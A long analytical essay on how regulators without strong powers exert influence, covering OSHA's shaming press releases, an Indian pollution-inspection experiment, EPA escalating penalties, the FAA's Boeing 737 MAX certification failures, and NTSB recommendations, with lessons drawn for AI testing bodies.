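The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces US workplace-safety rules. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they cover each year, and OSHA's fines are low, so the risk of a fine alone gives employers little reason to worry. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

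In April 2009, just before the change, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for faults that included missing guardrails and makeshift wiring. It immediately issued a press release suggesting that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers, and the local newspaper carried the story that day. Such publicity is itself a sanction, and it is hard to reverse because an employer that later gets a citation overturned has already been in the newspaper.

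Johnson used the threshold to measure the effect of the publicity on other employers. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is much more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below it. In his 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson found no sign of bunching on either side. He then compared later inspections of neighbouring workplaces in the same sector, whose managers were the most likely to read the story.

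OSHA did not follow its own rule consistently. According to Johnson's online appendix, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points in the main sample. Workplaces within 5 kilometres of an employer just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations at later inspections than those near an employer just below it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73% from an average of 2.3. Within 50 kilometres, the fall was about 30%.

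Other checks support the result. In the 2017 draft, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors or at made-up thresholds. The improvement also went beyond paperwork, as neighbours of an employer above the threshold had 47% fewer inspections triggered by deaths or other very serious accidents over the next three years.

The best-known estimate from this work compares press releases with inspections, OSHA's usual method. In the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) calculated that the agency would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The 2017 draft gave a figure of 40 or more, counting only neighbours within 5 kilometres. Johnson's 2022 slides pair the higher figure with a 50-kilometre radius, within which a press release led workplaces to improve about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. The 210 figure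 is imprecise, because Johnson's standard errors imply that the true fall in violations within 50 kilometres could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to about 52%.

The files needed to rerun the analysis are public, but there seems to be no published reanalysis yet.

### Whose reputation did employers worry about?

The press releases could have worked by making employers more afraid of OSHA, as in the worked example, or by making them fear for their own reputations. Johnson favours the second explanation, mainly because of where the effect appeared. In areas with many unionized workplaces, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at each later inspection of a neighbouring workplace. He found no improvement where unions were weak or in states with "right-to-work" laws, which limit unions' ability to collect fees from the workers they represent. He concludes that employers improved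 safety to avoid costly responses from workers, who can use bad publicity to demand better conditions or higher pay when they have the bargaining power.

The effect was also larger in areas served by smaller local newspapers, which were more likely to cover OSHA's releases. According to an article by the American Economic Association, publicity may therefore become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline, though social media might take over part of their role.

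Johnson's evidence that fear of OSHA doesn't explain employers' behavior is weaker than his evidence that workers mattered. He argues, for example, that employers who only wanted to avoid fines would have concentrated on the kinds of violation named in the press release. In the online appendix, violations of the named standards and of all other standards each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But violations of the named standards were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25% and the others by about 15%. This suggests that employers learned at least something about OSHA's priorities, though the difference may be due to chance.

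He also argues that the employers named in the releases improved afterwards, although they already knew all about OSHA's enforcement. This result is statistically significant only when he includes inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents; without them, it could easily be due to chance.

Employers' fear of their workers and their fear of the regulator may be hard to separate in practice, because workers can also report violations to the regulator. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) examine how the number of tips changes after OSHA's press releases. They note that employees often do not know about whistleblower programs, or doubt that regulators will follow up a tip. If the releases persuade workers that OSHA acts on tips, a nearby employer has reason to fear both its workers and the agency.

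### Choosing whom to inspect

Shimshack and Ward's results depend on regulators having discretion, since other mills learn little from a fine that the law required. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the value of discretion directly in the Indian state of Gujarat. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra inspections at random, instead of choosing where to send inspectors. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL.

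In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) reported that plants in the treatment group, which were assigned extra inspections, were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, and compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. They estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on their model of how plants and officials behave, whereas the weak effect of random inspections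 is a direct experimental result.

The experiment also suggests a limit to what discretion can achieve. The regulator targeted plants aggressively but had poor information about their pollution, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Penalties that escalate

Many regulators are lenient with a first offence and harsher with a repeat offender, as in the enforcement pyramid. This can work better than a uniform fine. Suppose a filter fails at a company's plant, a new one costs $4 million, and the company will break the rules every year until it replaces the filter. If the regulator warns the company in the first year and threatens a $5 million fine in the second, the company will buy the filter and pay no fine. A uniform annual fine could also persuade the company to buy the filter, but the regulator would collect it in the first year even from companies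 that meant to fix the problem at once.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much escalating penalties reduce the damage from air pollution in the United States, where the EPA fines repeat offenders more and can designate them "high priority violators". In its model, plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing that their record affects how the regulator will treat them later. The sample was 107,705 plants, according to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?* In the model, pollution damage would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped escalating penalties but kept total fines the same. Keeping the damage constant without escalation would require 519% more in fines.

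These very large effects are a model's predictions of what would happen if the EPA abandoned escalation, which nobody has observed. The model assumes that plants look ahead and understand how the regulator will respond. The exact percentages are harder to believe than the basic finding that a threat can prevent a lot of pollution even if the regulator seldom carries it out. A count of fines will miss that influence. The estimates also imply that the "high priority" label was itself costly to most plants, but the EPA's label came with the prospect of larger fines, so this result may not carry over to a body that can only label.

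### If a regulator can publish but cannot fine

Johnson's study is the most relevant to a body without formal powers because it separates the effect of publicity from that of fines. Employers just above and just below OSHA's threshold for issuing a press release paid nearly the same fines, so the difference in their neighbours' behaviour came from the press release. But almost every release announced a substantial fine, and the neighbours knew, or could learn from the newspaper, that OSHA could fine them too. The study therefore does not show how employers would respond to the same publicity from an agency that could not penalise them.

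In the worked example, suppose instead that the regulator cannot impose a fine and that bad publicity would cost the firm $3 million in lost business. Compliance still costs $4 million, so even a firm certain of exposure would prefer to violate the rule, and the regulator's reputation for readiness to publish cannot change that decision. The effect of publicity depends on the losses that other audiences can impose on the firm. OSHA's press releases worked where workers were strong enough to act on them. For an AI developer, the equivalent audience might be business customers or its own researchers, who are expensive to replace, but none of these four studies measured this.

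A report that an AI testing body sends privately to a developer is superficially more like the formal notices that had no detectable effect on paper mills, but it may tell the developer something new. The mills had reported their own discharges, so a notice told them little they didn't already know about their pollution. The studies of mills and workplaces provide little evidence about influence that works through a developer's trust in what outside testers tell it.

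In the Gujarat experiment, doubling inspections more than doubled citations but barely changed compliance, which suggests that an evaluation body shouldn't be judged by how many tests it completes. An evaluator probably has more influence if it knows which dangers to look for, but it has much less to gain from choosing whom to test, because there are only a few leading developers.

The small number of developers also means that the percentages in these studies do not apply to AI. Each mill's permit set a numerical limit that the mill might exceed month after month, so researchers could count violations across hundreds of mills. AI evaluators have no comparable record of similar firms breaking the same rule, and much of the harm they worry about has not happened. It is also unclear whether a single public decision would matter more or less among so few firms. Every developer would notice it,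 but each also deals with the officials directly, so it has less need to infer their intentions from how they treat a rival.

Publicity also depends on whether the government allows it. The Trump administration relaxed OSHA's press-release policy without changing the safety laws, and in 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

The most important difference may be access. OSHA can inspect a workplace even if the employer resented its last press release. A testing body that relies on a developer's consent has to consider that if it publishes harsh findings on one model, the developer could deny it early access to the next. Other developers could also conclude that cooperation is risky.

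## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. It must certify a new American airliner before any airline can put it into service, and FAA inspectors work inside Boeing's factories. But the FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of what it knew about the company's aircraft. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. Other countries then lost much of their trust in the FAA.

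### Approval at home, acceptance abroad

The aviation authority in a manufacturer's home country examines each new design, issues a type certificate if the design meets the rules, and oversees the factory. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. Countries that import aircraft could repeat the design examination, but that takes many specialist engineers. Before 2018 they largely accepted the FAA's findings on American aircraft, usually after a limited review of their own.

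Foreign aviation authorities deferred to the FAA more than foreign drug regulators deferred to the FDA. The drug regulators copied the FDA's methods but decided on each drug themselves, whereas the aviation authorities relied on the FAA's conclusions. Boeing also benefited, because one thorough approval at home opened most of the world market.

Part of this reliance is written into agreements. According to Money.ro's *Autoritatea europeană de reglementare a aviaţiei afirmă că îşi va retrage aprobarea*, a Romanian news report from 2024, the transatlantic agreement has the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each regulate their own manufacturers' factories and recognise each other's safety approvals. If one agency loses confidence in the other's checks, it can ask for consultations, and if those fail, it can suspend recognition after 30 days. Such steps are rare, but because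 they are possible, the FAA's standing in Europe depends on continued trust as well as on the agreement.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets some companies do certification work on its behalf under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Some of Boeing's own employees, known as authorized representatives, acted for the FAA in checking whether designs met the agency's requirements.

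The practical case for delegation is that Boeing employs far more specialists in its own aircraft than the FAA could, and delegating routine checks frees FAA staff to study whatever is new or risky. For this to work, the representatives have to tell the FAA about problems, and FAA staff need to know enough to recognise which parts of a design are risky.

Democratic House staff spent 18 months investigating how this worked on the MAX. Their report for the House Transportation Committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), documents four instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. A whistleblower also gave the staff the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

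Boeing had strong reasons to keep certification simple. It was competing with a new Airbus model, the A320neo, and it had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA had required that training.

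### What the FAA knew about the software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

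Boeing had several warnings about MCAS. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2016 another representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. His colleagues discounted his concerns, and he did not tell the FAA.

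Boeing also tried to keep MCAS from attracting attention. In June 2013 employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

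The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audits the department's agencies, including the FAA. Its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

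Boeing's secrecy partly excuses the FAA, since no regulator can assess what a company hides from it, but some of the people who had the information were supposed to be acting for the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share the documents recording the 10-second test. The committee's staff also blamed the FAA for asking too few questions and for poor communication between its own offices. Boeing's secrecy did so much damage because the FAA had few independent ways to learn what the company left out.

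### Two crashes and a late grounding

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive about the problem but left the MAX in service. That December, Boeing gave the agency a presentation on how it had developed MCAS. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

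China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU followed on March 12. Canada and then the United States grounded it on March 13. Other countries would normally have deferred to the FAA, which had certified the plane. The FAA waited for evidence connecting the two crashes and acted once it had identified similarities between them. Waiting for evidence is usually reasonable, but the agency had known for months about the software's role in the first crash. Foreign authorities no longer took its inaction as a sign that the plane was safe.

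EASA also refused to rely on the FAA's judgement of the repaired aircraft. It carried out its own review, including test flights by its own pilots, and cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. China did not allow flights to resume until 2023. This delay is a poor measure of trust in the FAA, since relations between China and the United States were bad and China had placed no major order with Boeing since 2017.

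### Why the dependence went unnoticed

An FAA certificate does not show whether the agency's engineers studied a system or accepted the manufacturer's description of it. As long as American airliners flew safely, other countries could treat the safety record as proof of the FAA's expertise, although much of that expertise belonged to Boeing. The FAA could not easily detect what its own engineers were missing, because they would not know to ask about a software change they had never heard of.

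Some insiders did see problems. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34% gave "fear of retribution" as one reason employees did not report safety issues. But this survey came after the crashes, and Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives was internal.

Any regulator that depends on the companies it regulates for expertise can have this problem, and in an industry with few accidents, it may go unnoticed until one happens. AI testing bodies could face a version of it because they depend on developers for access. A regulator could look for the problem earlier by having its own engineers redo a sample of the delegated work, but it would need specialists that delegation had allowed it to do without.

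### What failed, and who reacted

The FAA's technical reputation suffered the most directly of Carpenter's four dimensions, because the agency had certified a system it did not understand. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, acknowledged to Congress in May 2019 that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. The crashes also damaged the FAA's performative reputation, since preventing crashes was its main job.

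The procedural failure is harder to pin down, because the agency had followed its process and the process itself was at fault. But the House investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on Boeing's 787 airliner. They criticised weak enforcement too. The MAX's approved design included a warning that its two sensors disagreed, but the warning was inoperative on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing knew this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. When the committee published its findings in September 2020, the FAA had still not penalised the company for it.

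The moral charge against the FAA was that it served Boeing, which House investigators called "regulatory capture". Democrats produced the House report, but a Republican-led Senate investigation was also severe. In December 2020, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was reviewing the repaired MAX, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's inquiry. If they were right, the FAA was damaging its own reputation while trying to restore confidence in the aircraft.

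The FAA's audiences reacted differently. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, checked the design for itself. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, which strengthened the FAA's oversight of certification. Passengers could do much less, since few choose a flight by aircraft type. Their anger at Boeing is also hard to separate from any distrust of the FAA. Airlines kept ordering the MAX in large numbers, which suggests they did not expect passengers to avoid it for long.

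Boeing had benefited from the FAA's leniency, but it was also harmed when the FAA was discredited. Foreign authorities had accepted Boeing's aircraft largely because they trusted the FAA, and once they lost that trust, Boeing had to satisfy more of them separately.

### Stricter control and its relaxation

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody was seriously hurt. Investigators traced the accident to missing bolts, this time a production fault. Since taking over from Boeing in 2019, the FAA had issued the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself, so its own final check had failed to catch the problem.

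The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. The company had briefly built more than 50 a month before the crashes, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. The agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and approved a rise to 47 in May 2026, after reviewing the production lines. This resembles the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator eases its sanctions as a company improves. The cap was a powerful sanction because Boeing needed to build more planes to pay down its debt.

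Boeing seems to have changed its plans in ways the cap did not require. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company would raise monthly output in steps of five planes, about six months apart. He said its main MAX factory could not reach the 57 a month Boeing had once hoped for "with our current safety and quality processes". Ortberg had commercial reasons to avoid another accident, so the FAA may deserve only part of the credit.

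The FAA was slower to let Boeing issue final certificates again. From September 29, 2025, the company could issue them for some MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the agency's inspectors (FAA, 2025). On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue them for all planes of both types (FAA, 2026). It explained that production quality had been comparable over eight months whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It added that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they could catch problems sooner.

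The comparison is encouraging, but it could mean that Boeing's inspectors have become as reliable as the FAA's or that the final check seldom finds serious faults, whoever does it. The missing bolts make the second explanation hard to dismiss, though that explanation also supports the FAA's decision to move its inspectors elsewhere.

The return of these certificates also provides little evidence about how the FAA now approves designs, the step it got wrong with MCAS. The agency seems to have kept more of that work for itself. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 on August 3, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other safety-critical areas. In October it certified the larger MAX 10, the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

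### Whether strictness restored trust

The best evidence that trust recovered comes from Europe. In early 2024 EASA's acting head, Luc Tytgat, said that his agency would stop recognising American production approvals if necessary, though he saw no immediate need. Speaking personally, he said it would take more fatal accidents for EASA to take that step. But he also said that EASA and the FAA were working extremely well together. Money.ro reported that the FAA had just invited EASA to observe one of its audits of Boeing for the first time. In 2026 Tytgat's successor, Florian Guillermet, reported "very good progress" on the MAX 10 (CAPA, *Boeing reports certification progress for 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 and 777-9*).

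But Guillermet was describing EASA's own validation of the plane. EASA gained influence over Boeing's designs after the crashes and has kept it. The FAA has regained a good working relationship with EASA, but EASA relies less on FAA approval than it once did.

American auditors were less impressed with the FAA. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the agency, as structured, could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, even after the FAA's first reforms. Nine months after the panel accident, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of production still limited its ability to find and resolve problems, and that the agency still struggled to handle allegations of undue pressure inside Boeing. The FAA's audits were "not comprehensive enough" to identify key discrepancies, according to Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA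 oversight of Boeing production*.

The production cap was already in force when the auditors published their 2024 report. Limiting production requires legal power and some political courage, but not a detailed understanding of the aircraft. The cap could therefore show that the FAA was willing to act against Boeing, which mattered after the accusations of capture, without showing that the agency's technical judgement had improved.

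Staffing is still a problem in at least part of the agency. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that the FAA office overseeing United Airlines had a third of its inspector posts vacant, and that the agency sometimes used video for inspections it would usually do on site. His examples concerned airlines rather than Boeing, but an agency short of inspectors has more reason to rely on the companies it oversees.

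Politics also makes the FAA's recent decisions harder to interpret. The Trump administration has made Boeing central to its plans to revive American manufacturing, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million over alleged violations, including the panel accident, and also let it resume issuing some of the final certificates that clear jets for flight. In October 2026 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, presented the MAX 10's certification at Boeing's factory and called it a major win for American manufacturing, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The evidence may have justified all these decisions, but outsiders who suspected the FAA of favouring Boeing had little reason to change their minds.

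The evidence suggests that strictness helped the FAA counter the charge that it was unwilling to confront Boeing, but did much less to build confidence in its expertise. EASA's separate review of the MAX 10 may do more for that confidence, because European engineers can compare their findings on the same design with the FAA's.

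## The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Alaska Airlines accident of January 2024. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise the workers who left out the bolts, and found that the FAA's weak enforcement and auditing had contributed. The NTSB sent recommendations to both but could not require them to act, because it cannot make safety rules, fine companies or ground aircraft. Among the older American safety agencies, it is therefore the most similar to an AI testing body without legal powers.

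### Independence and the duty to respond

Congress created the board in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 it moved the board outside the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies. The department includes the FAA, which writes aviation rules and runs air traffic control, so the FAA's decisions may contribute to a crash. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

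The board's investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses. They look for causes and do not assign legal blame. The law bars using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The board's recommendations are not binding, but the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written response within 90 days. The Secretary can agree to adopt all or part of a recommendation, or refuse, and must give a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing (OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*). The Secretary also reports to Congress on the recommendations, and the board sends Congress its comments on that report (FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 1135*).

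This duty puts officials' reasons for inaction on record, where legislators and reporters can use them after the next accident, but it doesn't force the department to act on a hazard. The department has not always complied. In 2002 Congress passed a law requiring it and its pipeline-safety office to "fully comply" with the duty. Companies and state governments have no such duty. The first tip in the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* is "Please respond," and the board asks companies and states to reply within 90 days too, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

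### The party system

The board has only about 400 employees, so it cannot keep specialists in every kind of aircraft, train, ship and pipeline. It invites organizations involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties". After an airliner crash these usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Each party supplies technical experts, who work under NTSB investigators in groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help establish the facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but only the board's staff write the analysis and only its members vote on the probable cause.

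A company that takes part can learn about a fault months before the final report and fix it at once. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, meaning improvements that its investigations brought about without a formal recommendation. For example, after a Philadelphia-area light rail vehicle hit the post at the end of its track, the transit agency cut the speed limit for trains approaching stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The board itself decides which improvements to count, and some would have happened anyway. Still, these actions are probably the best evidence in the older cases that companies and agencies will act on technical findings from an outsider that cannot punish them.

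The danger is that the parties know more than the investigators and have a great deal to lose. In *Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 study that the board commissioned, the research institute RAND concluded that the board needed the parties' expertise, but that companies expecting lawsuits over a crash had an inherent conflict of interest. Courts could not admit the board's finding of probable cause as evidence, but the finding could still influence how lawyers argued and settled a case. The risk was greatest in complex accidents, where the board's staff were least able to check what the parties' specialists told them. RAND recommended keeping the system and adding independent experts from places such as universities and government laboratories.

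The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX created a similar conflict. The NTSB is better protected because its investigators lead the work and can compel companies to hand over evidence. It can also punish a party by cutting off its access to the investigation. After Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines investigation in June 2024, the board stopped sharing investigative information with the company but could still subpoena its records.

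### Four in five recommendations

As of its 2025 report, the board had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000 of them. It says recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases.

The board closes a recommendation when it is satisfied with the recipient's response or when it gives up. It counts a case as a success if the recipient did what it asked, did more, or did something different that the board considers good enough. Refusals and failures to reply count against the success rate. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%, and does not explain the difference.

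The rate excludes all open recommendations, including those whose recipients have given the board an answer it considers unacceptable. At the end of 2025, the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard had 197 of these.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Still open after an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
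| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Rest of the department, and the Coast Guard | 17 | 1 | 37 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The highway safety agency had a perfect success rate in 2025, although the board was unhappy with its response to 62 other recommendations. A refusal may not count toward the rate for years. In 2019 the board asked the FAA to hold all commercial airplane and helicopter tours to one set of standards. The FAA maintained that its existing approach was adequate, but the board did not record a failure until 2025.

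Easy recommendations also raise the acceptance rate. After a ship's anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the board asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, which it did in March 2025. That bulletin counts as much as a recommendation that puts new equipment on every airliner. The board also counts each recipient separately when it closes a recommendation, so a modest request to many companies can outweigh a major one to the FAA. In 2025 the FAA accepted 60% of the recommendations that the board closed, while recipients outside both the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard accepted 94%.

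A lifetime average also changes slowly. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, put the success rate at almost 82% when the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The figure has hardly moved since, but a recent decline at one agency might not show up in it. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism center's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

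The 82% figure therefore shows that recipients eventually take acceptable action on most of the recommendations the board closes. It doesn't measure how quickly they act, how much the changes matter, or whether recipients would have made the changes anyway.

### Helicopters over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which the FAA had drawn beside the east bank of the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33.

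NTSB investigators calculated from the FAA's charts that a helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33. The gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted over the river or the airplane came in low.

They also found many earlier near misses, and the FAA could have seen the danger in its own records before the crash. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. FAA data and voluntary safety reports going back to 2011 showed that at least once a month a helicopter had come close enough to set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which tells the pilots to climb or descend.

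The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) called the risk "intolerable". It urged the FAA to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and to find helicopters another route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted both recommendations on March 11, the day the board published the report, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Permanent FAA Actions* (2025). Three days later the FAA (2025) went further than the board had asked by announcing that it was closing the stretch permanently. In January 2026 it put the restrictions into a binding regulation.

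The board deserves only part of the credit, because the FAA had already restricted helicopters over the river on January 31, two days after the crash (U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Announces New FAA Action to Ensure Safety in Airspace* (2025)). But that restriction was temporary and due to expire at the end of March. The board gave the FAA a public, technical case for making it permanent.

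The recommendation was also easy to carry out. Runway 33 handled about 4% of the airport's arrivals, and the FAA could close the route without asking airlines to buy anything. After 67 deaths close to the Capitol, few politicians would have wanted to defend keeping it open.

### Automatic train control

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the board asked the FRA to look into requiring automatic train control, which stops a train if its engineer misses a signal. Later versions, known as positive train control, compare each train's position and speed with the limits ahead and apply the brakes if the engineer does not.

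The board repeated its advice after further collisions and put the technology on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. Railroads objected to the cost, and the FRA did not require it nationwide. In September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles ran a red signal while its engineer was texting. It hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress was already working on a rail-safety bill, and the following month it required positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

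Congress set a 2015 deadline but later extended it, and railroads finished the work in December 2020, 51 years after the Darien collision. By then, about 300 people had died in more than 150 accidents that the board had investigated and believed the technology could have prevented.

The FRA had a serious argument for waiting. When it wrote the detailed rules in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The money might have saved more lives elsewhere. The board doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits before making a recommendation, so it can more easily speak plainly about a hazard. But this also gives regulators a legitimate reason to refuse some of its advice, so it would not necessarily be desirable for them to accept all of it.

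The board can reasonably claim that it kept a workable solution in front of Congress for decades. However, Congress passed the law only after a disaster, and the railroads installed the equipment because the law required it.

### Days or decades

The two cases differ in many ways, but for the Washington collision the NTSB also simulated the effect of equipment it had recommended. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), but the FAA never required it. The board's simulations indicated that an ADS-B In system with alerts could have warned the crews up to 59 seconds before impact (AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*).

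The FAA used to call ADS-B In equipment unnecessary but now says it supports the equipment, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*. The Senate and House passed competing bills, and the board publicly criticised the House version for weakening its advice. On November 17, 2026, the two chambers agreed to require the equipment on civilian aircraft, but they had not settled the rules for military aircraft (Walsh (2026), *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

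The FAA accepted the helicopter recommendations within a day, while Congress was still working on the ADS-B In requirement 18 years after the board first recommended it. The same board made both recommendations to the same regulator, so the board's reputation cannot explain much of the difference. Cost and the number of people who had to agree probably explain more.

### What the board's influence depends on

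Because the board has a legal right to evidence, it can contradict a company or the FAA and still be able to investigate them next time. It also publishes under its own name. It had made more than 19,000 pages of evidence about the Washington collision public before the January 2026 vote on its final report, which contained 50 recommendations. Legislators and victims' families could use that evidence without relying on the FAA's account. The families' group organised the event at the Capitol where senators announced the November agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

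Visible accidents bring the board attention it could hardly get otherwise. Investigators can point to wreckage and a known number of deaths, whereas AI testers are usually warning of accidents that haven't happened and have to persuade people that they could. The board had warned about train control and ADS-B In for years, but Congress acted on each only after a crash.

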